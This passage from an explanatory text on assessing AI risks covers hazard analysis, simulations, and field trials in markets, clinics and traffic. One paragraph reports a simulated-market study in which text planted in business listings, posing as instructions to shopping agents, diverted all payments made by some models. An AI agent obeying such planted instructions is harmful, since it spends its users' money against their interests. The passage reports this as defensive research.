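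Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and three colleagues got a more even result in a comparison published in 2019. They applied STPA and the older failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through the parts of a system and ask how each can fail, to the same collision avoidance system for cars. They found nearly all the types of hazard with both methods. FMEA was better for component failures, while STPA was better for software errors and slightly better for interactions between components. This contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything other methods do, but it supports using STPA for systems that depend heavily on software. The comparison covers only one system, and other analysts might have done better or worse with either method. Mylius also concedes that other systematic methods might have identified the same causes in his AI example.

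Counting hazards is a poor test because analysts can lengthen a list by splitting one hazard into five. The blind comparisons in the handbook are a better test. Researchers could give teams the designs of systems that later had accidents, withhold the outcome, and check which lists contained the cause. They would have to limit the length of the lists, because a list of 500 scenarios is more likely to include the cause but is little help to managers choosing what to fix.

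### Choosing what to fix without probabilities

By design, STPA does not rank scenarios by likelihood. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, and Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way that probability calculations require. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a figure such as "one software error per million hours". But patients do arrive partly at random, and a hospital with a limited budget has to decide which of 200 scenarios to deal with first.

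A rough calculation can help once STPA has identified the scenario. Suppose that a unit reports two free beds, that the hospital's own patients arrive at random at an average of two an hour, and that nobody leaves. The chance that both beds have gone is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

where m is the average number of arrivals since the count. For an hour-old count, m is 2 and the chance is about 59 per cent. For a five-minute-old count, m is 1/6 and the chance is about 1 per cent. The region now has a strong argument for paying for faster updates. It would not have made this calculation unless someone had first suspected that the counts were old.

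Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to connect the two approaches more formally. They observe that researchers use STPA to identify risks but not to evaluate them, and that standard risk formulas have no term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They propose adding one, with values from just above 0 up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged and anything higher increases it. A hospital with an accurate AI system but untrained coordinators would therefore get a higher risk score than its failure rates alone would give. The value is difficult to choose. Flehmig and colleagues suggest measuring factors such as transparency, operators' competence and safety culture, but they leave open how to combine the results into one number. The extra term therefore adds a judgement to the formula, and nobody will know whether it improves the estimate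 until somebody tests the scores against accident records.

### Markets without a single controller

STPA is most natural to apply where someone is in charge. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic control. If every airline could land whenever it liked, too many planes would arrive at the busiest airports at 5 p.m., so a single authority spaces them out. The hospital region has a duty manager who can do something similar. Nobody has that power in a rental market where several websites publish price estimates.

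An analyst can still draw the competition authority as a controller that has few control actions, gets feedback on rising rents months late and cannot inspect the websites' models. The analysis can be most useful when it reveals a missing control. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, American regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares, and an STPA of the stock market could have shown beforehand that this control was missing. Mylius notes that researchers have also used a related accident-investigation method to study the financial crisis of 2008, although that is easier because the losses have already happened.

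Before an accident, the participants in a market may not agree on what counts as a loss. A higher rent harms the tenant and benefits the landlord, so someone with political authority must decide whose interests the analysis will protect. Tacit collusion also fits poorly into STPA's four types of unsafe control action, because a seller that keeps its price unchanged does nothing dangerous by itself, and the harm arises only because its rivals do the same.

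It is even harder to capture how the people being controlled will react. Four kinds of unsafe action are enough to cover an instruction to a thruster or a request for a hospital bed, because the analyst knows roughly what will follow. If the competition authority bans one form of price estimate, thousands of landlords will decide separately whether to lower their rents, switch to another website or sell. The diagram has one arrow from the authority to all the landlords and doesn't show how many will make each choice.

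## Simulating societies of people and AI agents

To predict how a ban on one form of price estimate would affect rents, an analyst has to describe how landlords behave and then calculate the combined effect of their choices. A computer simulation does this calculation by taking a starting state and repeatedly applying rules for how it changes. The rules can describe totals or individual people, or the analyst can have a language model make the decisions.

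### Stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics, the method Forrester founded, describes a society by its totals. A stock is a quantity that builds up, such as empty flats or undecided appeals, and flows fill or drain it. For an appeals office the basic equation is

backlog next month = backlog now + new appeals − appeals decided

The analyst enters the starting level of each stock, what each flow depends on and how long each effect takes. The program returns a curve showing each stock's level over time.

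Feedback arises when a flow depends on a stock. Suppose 1,000 people a month appeal against an AI system's decisions, and the office could decide 1,100 appeals a month if nobody interrupted it. People who are waiting phone to ask about their cases, and every 20 appeals in the backlog cost the office one decision a month:

appeals decided = 1,100 − backlog/20

With 2,000 appeals waiting, the office resolves appeals just as fast as new ones arrive. A smaller backlog shrinks, while a larger one grows, which brings more calls and slows the office further.

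A remedy can fail because it starts too late. Suppose a fault in the AI system pushes the backlog to 2,900, and the agency hires staff who can decide another 50 appeals a month. The extra staff raise the tipping point from 2,000 to 3,000. If they start after two months, the backlog has reached 2,992 and slowly begins to fall, but if they start after three, it has reached 3,042 and keeps growing.

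Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025), in *SYMBIOSIS*, argue that feedback and delays make society so complex that AI developers tend to ignore it, and therefore know too little about the setting their product will enter. System dynamics could help them, but its specialised notation deters newcomers. The three Google researchers therefore built a platform that collects published models and uses a language model to translate their diagrams into ordinary language and back. They accept that AI still interprets causal structures imperfectly, so users would have to check the translations.

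### Individuals with fixed rules

The appeals model treats all claimants alike. In an agent-based simulation, each simulated person or company follows a rule of its own. After the ban on price estimates, for example, landlord i might follow the rule

switch to a rival website if at least hᵢ other landlords have switched

The analyst enters a threshold hᵢ for each landlord and decides who can see whose choices. The program returns every landlord's choice and the total.

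Suppose 100 landlords have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The landlord with threshold 0 switches immediately, which persuades the one with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 switch. If the second landlord's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would switch. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a model of the average landlord would not capture the difference. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published this example in 1978, with rioters in place of landlords.

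Researchers also use such models to test which results hold when the rules change. In Sugarscape, a well-known early simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, agents gather and store sugar. Tyson (1997), in *Artificial Societies*, reports that wealth consistently ended up very unequal under many variations of the rules and surroundings. The result is robust, but because many different rules produce it, an economist can't infer from unequal wealth in a real society which of those rules people follow.

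### Language models as agents

In the newest kind of simulation, a language model makes each agent's decisions, so researchers do not have to write all of the behaviour by hand, as *ABSClaw* (2026) points out. They give each agent a description of its situation, a list of possible actions and often a memory. The results include the agents' messages as well as their choices, which helps when researchers are studying bargaining or complaining.

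The drawback is that the simulation no longer contains a threshold like hᵢ for the analyst to inspect or adjust. She can reword the instructions, but has to infer from the agents' behaviour what rule they now follow. *ODD+LLM* (2026) offers a checklist for reporting such studies, which includes the exact version of the model, the order in which agents act, the number of repeated runs, the effect of different wording and a comparison with humans or simpler agents.

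### Searching for dangerous conditions

To study risk with a simulation, an analyst runs it many times with different assumptions and looks for combinations that lead to serious harm. She then adds a safeguard and checks how many of those combinations still lead to it.

Simulations of the appeals office can, for example, let the number of new appeals vary randomly from month to month. With a standard deviation of 100, a backlog of 1,500 gets out of control in about 5 per cent of runs and a backlog of 1,900 in about 37 per cent, although both are below the tipping point. If the extra staff are already at work, a backlog of 1,900 gets out of control in fewer than one run in 1,000.

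That looks like a strong case for hiring, but it depends on how much time the phone calls take, which the analyst may only have guessed:

| Waiting appeals that cost one decision a month | Tipping point now | Tipping point with extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

In the first row, a backlog of 1,900 is fairly safe without new staff, but in the last row it will probably get out of control even with them. The agency should therefore find out how long the calls take before deciding how many people to hire.

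These runs compare safeguards, but they do not forecast the month in which the office will fail or the size of next year's backlog. Some agent-based models do forecast figures such as national output, but they need detailed data on the starting conditions. Comparing safeguards requires less, because the analyst only has to know which one works better across the range of plausible conditions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economic Simulations with AI* similarly describes its models as "sandboxes" for exploring policies before checking the results against real data and expert judgement. But the analyst still has to choose which conditions to include. If the analyst had not thought of the phone calls, every run would have shown an office that could clear its backlog.

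### A market of shopping agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, invented the customers and the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one.

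Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The researchers scored a purchase by

benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer whose agent buys it for $17 at a restaurant with parking gains $23. If the restaurant has no parking, she loses the $17.

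When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With an ordinary text search, the leading commercial models did worse but still beat a buyer who picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the extras.

Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 in the restaurant market reduced total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

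The agents also favoured whichever business replied first. They accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though in the mildest case it was 4.5 times. Taking the first of several equally good offers does not harm a customer, but sellers who noticed the habit would have reason to invest in speed instead of quality or lower prices. The experiment could not show this happening because its businesses did not learn from one purchase to the next.

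In another test, some businesses' descriptions included either false claims, such as invented awards, or text posing as instructions to the customer's agent. Nearly all of these attempts failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the fake instructions often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models.

These percentages describe models from 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. The method can remain useful, because a company can rerun the simulated market with a new model or safeguard. For instance, it could hold all offers for a minute, deliver them together in random order, and check whether customers do better.

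### A town where money stops moving

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), from the company Karela Technologies, ran a larger simulation. They placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The simulated district had 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The program tracked every rupee, so the researchers could follow money between accounts.

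Raising the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, from one every two hours to six an hour, multiplied business revenue by 4.62, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each took in 3.07 times as much. Wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, so they fell from 90 to 20 per cent of revenue. Owners changed the price of about 0.3 per cent of menu items at both arrival rates.

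In a separate test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still held almost 97 per cent of the money. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

The experiment only weakly supports the conclusion that an economy run by AI agents would enrich owners and leave workers behind. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run, and the design made the starting prices sticky. Owners may not have considered raising wages. Regmi and colleagues accept that a reminder in the instructions might restore the link between revenue and wages, but they did not test one.

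Replacing one language model with another changed every outcome the researchers measured, and median wealth fell by 23 per cent. Each outcome changed in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, although with only six pairs of runs the researchers could have missed one.

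The length of a run could also change the conclusion. After two simulated weeks, only 21 per cent of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, which would suggest a rigid society. After 12 weeks, 45 per cent had moved. There were only five longer runs, four of 12 weeks and one of 26, but every 12-week run showed more movement than every two-week run.

### How a correct total can come from wrong rules

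A simulation can match a known total even when its simulated people behave quite unlike real ones. Suppose 40 per cent of benefit claimants miss each monthly report, and a simulation reproduces this figure exactly. The real claimants who miss reports are the same people every month, perhaps because they have no internet access, while in the simulation every claimant has a 40 per cent chance of missing each report.

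The agency now considers stopping payments after three missed reports in a row. In the simulation, 6.4 per cent of claimants (0.4³) lose their money after three months, but in reality 40 per cent do. The old total could not show this error because the simulated and real populations produce the same total, and the difference between them matters only under the new rule. Lucas made a similar objection to economic models that fitted past data.

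Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found errors of this kind when they used language-model agents to repeat an experiment first run on people. Players were connected in a network, and each round they chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or defect. When two neighbours cooperated, each earned 7 points. When only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. When both defected, neither earned anything.

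The researchers tried nine models and kept the one whose overall level of cooperation came closest to the human data. As with people, cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off. When each player had four neighbours, the agents cooperated in 29 per cent of rounds on average, compared with 37 per cent for people. Part of this agreement arises because the researchers chose the model for its closeness to the human data.

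Individual agents matched people less well. In the same network, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents' rates. The agents also differed from people in how they decided whether to cooperate. After cooperating in one round, their chance of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points for a given share of cooperating neighbours. When they had defected, having more cooperative neighbours changed their chance of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but did not correct these decision rules.

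Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a simulation that matches an observed total may be enough to forecast that total under similar conditions. Predicting how people will respond to a new incentive also requires the right rules for individual behavior. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found simulated people often vary too little. Some of those studies also found that a model can describe how people's answers are distributed but fail to reproduce that distribution when it answers repeatedly.

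### Testing agents against human experiments

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared how twelve models played several kinds of game with published results for human players. One was a shared-fund game like the one Willis and colleagues used. Four players receive 20 points each round and decide how many to contribute, and each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player. People usually start by contributing about half their points and contribute much less by the tenth round.

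Eight of the eleven language models with enough data matched people's giving in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start. In a much older kind of simulation, whose players follow a fixed rule of giving more when others give more, giving fell from 48 to 7 per cent. This reproduced the decline seen in people, which ten of the eleven language models did not.

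The benchmark also included a policy change that let players pay to take points away from one another. This kind of punishment raised contributions in the human experiment, but it lowered the agents' final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. An official who tested a system of fines on those agents could have rejected a policy that works on people.

Models may do better on famous experiments because their training data describes them. To check for this, Bin Tareaf altered a bargaining game in which one player offers another a share of 100 points. Normally both players get nothing if the second refuses, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, refusing paid the second player 40 points, so it made sense to refuse anything lower. Only one of the twelve models adjusted its limit correctly. Another refused offers of 30 or less but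 accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the limit people set in the original game but wrong for the new payoffs. A new policy resembles the altered game, because the training data cannot include people's responses to it.

Listing the same two actions in the opposite order also reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such purely formal changes had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in what the agents knew or how the instructions framed the game.

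The benchmark has its own limits. A single researcher created it and used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The model that found the right limit in the altered game was the only one trained to reason, so the strongest current systems may do much better. The human results came mostly from university participants in Western countries, and people elsewhere may behave differently.

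### When the real actors are AI agents

Researchers can reply that agents need not resemble people if the system under study will consist of AI agents. This is a good defence of Magentic Marketplace. A company that plans to let GPT-4.1 shop for its customers needs to know how GPT-4.1 responds to a first offer, and a human benchmark would be irrelevant. The defence is weaker for the simulated town, unless someone intends to let language models run a town's businesses and spend its wages.

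Even in a market of AI agents, the simulated agents have to resemble the ones that companies will deploy. The town's results changed with the language model, and in Bin Tareaf's games, changing the order of two options sometimes changed behaviour. A company would have to test the exact version, instructions and tools it will release, and repeat the test after each update. It usually cannot test its competitors' exact agents, so it would have to try a range of plausible substitutes.

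People also remain part of the system, but these simulations leave out many of their reactions. In Magentic Marketplace, customers have fixed wishes and never complain, return a purchase or stop using an assistant that chose badly. Business owners do not rewrite their agents' instructions after losing sales, and fraudsters do not refine a trick that failed. In the town, tourists arrive at a rate the researchers set, however poor the service, and there is no government to respond if wages lag behind revenue.

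Bansal and colleagues suggest adding human participants and letting agents learn over repeated purchases. An analyst can also add a rule for how people react, such as a customer leaving after two bad purchases, and vary that number to see whether it changes which safeguard works best. If it does, the company has to find out how many bad purchases it takes for real customers to leave.

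## Large-scale experiments in real services and markets

A company can also watch real customers to learn when they give up on its shopping assistant. But customers who choose to use an assistant may be busier or more patient than those who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix up the effect of the assistant with the effect of those differences. In a randomised trial, the company decides by chance who gets the assistant. If enough people take part, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody recorded.

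### Effects missing from everyone's model

An experimenter can detect an effect without knowing how it comes about. In the appeals office, waiting claimants phoned to ask about their cases, and a simulation that left out the calls wrongly showed no problem. Suppose a region has 40 such offices and introduces an AI system in 20 of them, chosen at random. If the system leads to more appeals, claimants will start phoning and the backlog will grow faster in those 20 offices than in the rest, a difference the analyst can measure without knowing about the calls.

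She has to measure more than how often decisions are correct, or she will miss the backlog. The comparison also shows the size of an effect but not its cause, so she can't tell from it whether a separate phone line would help. Even so, a randomised trial can overturn a belief that everyone involved shares, as METR's did with programmers' belief that AI had made them faster.

### When one person's treatment affects another

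In the standard analysis, the experimenter subtracts the untreated group's average outcome from the treated group's. The result is correct only if each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. In markets, one participant's treatment often affects another's outcome, which is called interference and breaks this condition.

Suppose 100 sellers on a website share 1,000 sales a month. The site gives half of them, chosen at random, an AI pricing tool that undercuts rivals by a few cents. Shoppers buy no more than before, so the sellers with the tool gain exactly what the others lose:

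| Sellers with the tool | Sales of each seller with it | Sales of each seller without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| 50 | 11 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | – |

The trial shows a gain of 2 sales per seller. If the site relies on this result, it will expect 200 extra sales a month from giving everyone the tool, and it will get none. Recruiting more sellers would not help, because a trial with a million of them would produce the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

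The site needs to know the total effect, which compares a market where everyone has the tool with one where nobody does. If Tᵢ is 1 when seller i has the tool and 0 otherwise, then seller i's sales are a function of all 100 assignments, Yᵢ(T₁, …, T₁₀₀), and

total effect = average of Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1) − average of Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0)

The trial observed neither of these two situations. It observed one of the many possible ways to give the tool to half the sellers.

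Interference can also hide an effect. In the German petrol study, margins in areas with two stations rose only if both adopted pricing software. An experimenter who gave the software to one station in each such area would probably have found no effect and concluded that it doesn't harm drivers. Trials can also miss effects when people share what they learn. If half the users of a payment app get a warning about a new fraud and tell their friends in the other half, both groups lose less money, and the trial understates how useful the warning is.

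### Randomising whole towns or whole weeks

If sellers in different towns don't compete, the site can randomise towns instead of sellers, giving the tool to every seller in some towns and to none in the others. Sellers average 10 sales in both groups of towns, so the trial correctly shows no gain.

This design costs precision, because sellers in one town have a lot in common. A rainy month or a new factory affects all of them, so 100 sellers from one town provide less information than 100 sellers from all over the country. Statisticians express the loss as the design effect, the factor by which the number of participants has to grow:

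design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of sellers in each town, or cluster. The ICC (intracluster correlation) is the share of the variance in sales that comes from differences between towns. The formula follows from the earlier one for agencies with correlated losses, with the ICC in place of ρ.

With 100 sellers per town and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. A trial that would need 2,000 sellers if the site assigned them individually therefore needs 11,900, or 119 towns. Choosing bigger towns hardly helps, because a town of 100 sellers provides as much information as about 17 independent sellers, and a town of 1,000 as much as about 20. The site needs more towns, and a country may not have enough that are separate markets.

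A switchback experiment randomises time periods instead. Each week the site randomly gives the tool to all its sellers or to none, and it later compares the weeks with and without the tool. This doesn't require separate towns, but one week can affect the next. A shopper may see a low price in a week with the tool and buy the following week, when sellers don't have it, which makes the tool look worse than it is. Longer periods reduce this problem but leave fewer periods to compare.

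A third design randomly assigns both buyers and sellers to groups and makes the change only when the buyer and the seller are both in the treated group. It suits changes that a site can show to one pair at a time, such as a discount, but not a tool that sets a single price for all buyers.

### Airbnb's test of its own experiments

Researchers can measure interference by running both kinds of trial at once. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) did this on the home-rental site Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. The experiment covered 2,602,782 listings over six days in March 2019 and tested a rise in the fee Airbnb adds to the price.

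To determine which homes compete, the researchers first grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search session into clusters of up to 1,000. In a random quarter of the clusters, a separate coin toss decided whether each listing got the higher fee. In the remaining clusters, all listings in the same cluster got the same fee.

The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were randomised individually, but by only 0.277 when they were randomised in whole clusters. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference, about 20 per cent of the first figure (give or take 9 percentage points), to interference. Guests who saw a higher fee on one home could book a similar one next door with the lower fee, unless every home in the area charged more. The usual design of randomising individual listings would have led Airbnb to overestimate the lost bookings by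 about a quarter.

The true bias is probably larger, because guests also compare homes in different clusters, and the researchers call their figure a lower bound. As expected, clustering also made the estimates less precise. The clustered part of the experiment had three times as many listings as the other part but about the same margin of error.

The interference seems to come from guests' choices between listings rather than from hosts copying one another's prices. In one month, only 13 per cent of hosts searched for specific dates in their own area, and only 21 per cent looked at another listing there. The estimated bias was also larger where homes outnumbered guests (29 per cent) than where most homes would have filled up anyway (12 per cent). Competition for guests would produce this pattern, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

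An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), describes another of the team's trials, which was closer to the AI pricing tool. Airbnb uses machine learning to suggest prices to hosts, and the trial compared the existing algorithm with a new one that generally suggested higher prices. The new algorithm appeared to reduce bookings when listings were assigned individually, but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they were assigned in clusters. The best estimate was that interference accounted for 54 per cent of the apparent effect, but even with 4.6 million listings the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for none. Many hosts ignore the suggestions, so the new algorithm had little effect on actual prices, which made the bias from interference hard to detect.

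Both trials were short. The fee trial lasted less than a week, which was long enough for guests to choose another home but probably not for hosts to rethink their prices or leave the site. Randomising by cluster corrects for competition during the trial but not for what people do after it ends.

### Mammograms in Sweden

Interference is a smaller problem in medical screening, because how doctors read one woman's X-ray has little effect on whether another woman has cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) could therefore assign women individually. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

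In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each image for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These cancers are often more dangerous than those found at screening. The investigators wanted to check that less reading would not let many more of them through, so they decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women with AI support (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio was 0.88, with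 a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support passed because the upper end was below 1.20.

The *Lancet*'s press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), claimed on this basis that AI support reduces such diagnoses by 12 per cent. The trial does not establish that, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance and the margin of error includes an increase of 18 per cent.

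The trial was designed to show that AI would do no harm, but it also produced evidence of a benefit in the number of cancers found at screening. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which the investigators reported only as evidence that detection had not fallen. In the full trial, radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers and those without it found 262, an increase of 29 per cent, with almost no more false alarms.

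The size of the benefit is harder to determine. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the more optimistic explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

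The same puzzle affects the trial's sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, which was 73.8 per cent in the control group and 80.5 per cent in the AI group. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found, and only later screening rounds can show how important those are. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

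### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

The Swedish radiologists saw the AI's marks on the images they were reading, but at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, it was unclear whether busy staff would respond to AI advice at all. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. A tool called AI Consult sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at each stage of a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing, and they make the decision in either case.

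Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the signals without showing them to anyone. This let the researchers see how often clinicians without the tool would have left a red signal unresolved.

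In the first month, clinicians who saw the red signals left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than clinicians who did not. Penda's staff checked the signals and found most of them sound. They then watched clinicians at work and found causes for the small difference that testing had not revealed. So many clinicians were using the tool at once that its answers arrived too late to be useful. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

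Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed an enthusiast in each clinic and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The tool's effect grew after these changes. Testing GPT-4o on written cases would have measured the quality of its advice, which was not the main problem.

108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Clinicians also seemed to learn, as the share of their visits that initially drew a red signal fell from 45 to 35 per cent.

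These figures have two weaknesses. The doctors judged written notes, and a tool that prompts people to write more complete notes may improve the notes more than the care. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interference may have narrowed the gap between the groups, since clinicians in the same clinic talk to one another and may have passed on the tool's advice.

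*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the rest, according to the medical education site ReachMD. Clinicians with the tool again made better decisions, but the difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant.

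The tool may still help patients. Only about 200 treatments failed in the whole trial. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly a fifth in the failure rate to a rise of nearly two fifths, and it is wider still because each clinician treated many patients. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients. Benefits can also be real and important but too rare to change an average. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

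### How many people it takes to rule out a rare harm

Rare harms are as hard to detect as rare benefits. Suppose that n people use an AI system in a trial and none of them suffers a certain harm. If the true risk is p per person, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance is 5 per cent:

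(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 people have used a system without harm, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people without harm. If 20 million people then use the system, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would harm about 2,000 people.

The rule assumes that the harm never happens without the AI system, so a single case would be enough to show that the system causes it. Most harms have other causes too. If 1 family in 10,000 is evicted each year without the AI system, and the system doubles that rate, a trial needs about 470,000 families, half of them not exposed to the system, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

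Shared failures are even harder to rule out, because they don't affect the people in a trial independently. Suppose 30,000 claimants use a benefits system for 60 days without trouble. That is good evidence against a fault that affects one claimant at a time. But if a bad update could stop everyone's payments on the same day, the trial has only 60 observations of that risk, not 30,000, and its result is still consistent with a risk of 3/60, or 5 per cent, a day. Running the trial for longer or in separate systems would reduce that figure, but adding claimants would not.

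### A few controlled cars in traffic

The benefit of a treatment can also go mostly to people who don't receive it. On a busy road, when one driver brakes slightly too hard, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards through the traffic, even without an accident or roadworks. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb the wave, which helps everyone behind it.

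Researchers first tested this with 21 or 22 cars driving in a single lane round a 260-metre circular track, as *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes. In one run, a stop-and-go wave had formed after about 90 seconds. The researchers then switched on one car's automatic speed control, and the wave died down. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave returned when a human took over that car again. This simple switchback is persuasive because the same drivers drove on the same track under both conditions.

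In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville with 100 partly automated cars, the largest such test on an open highway at the time. Roadside cameras on poles tracked every vehicle. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed one part of the test, in which a single car drove differently in one of four lanes. Traffic speeds became more even, although drivers on a real highway can overtake or cut in.

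Comparing the controlled car with its neighbours might have shown little difference, because all of them were driving in the same smoother traffic. The researchers needed the cameras to see the effect on the whole road. But the result for one car does not show the combined effect of 100, and traffic on an open road varies from one morning to the next. To separate the cars' effect from this variation, researchers would have to switch the control on and off at random over many days.

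### NIST's field tests

Few AI developers can stage a trial on a highway or in a chain of clinics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American federal agency for measurement standards, has tried to develop a cheaper test. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) examines what happens when people use AI in realistic settings. NIST (2024) argues in its plan for the pilot that checking a model's answers against a key is not enough for this, because people use language models for so many purposes and in so many contexts.

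ARIA has three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators check that a system can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it as they normally would, and evaluators look for good and bad effects. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Testers used the applications in three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Evaluators then annotated the conversations and gave the testers questionnaires.

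Combining the levels of testing is useful because red teamers can provoke failures that may never occur in ordinary use, and may miss problems for ordinary users that they wouldn't think of. But conversations and questionnaires capture only what happens between one person and one system. ARIA's field testers could not have revealed that a pricing tool takes sales from other sellers, or that clinicians write their notes too late to benefit from advice. NIST says the programme may later cover broader effects, such as those on the workforce. Measuring these would require data on outcomes in real workplaces and a comparison group.

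### Conditions for an experiment on society

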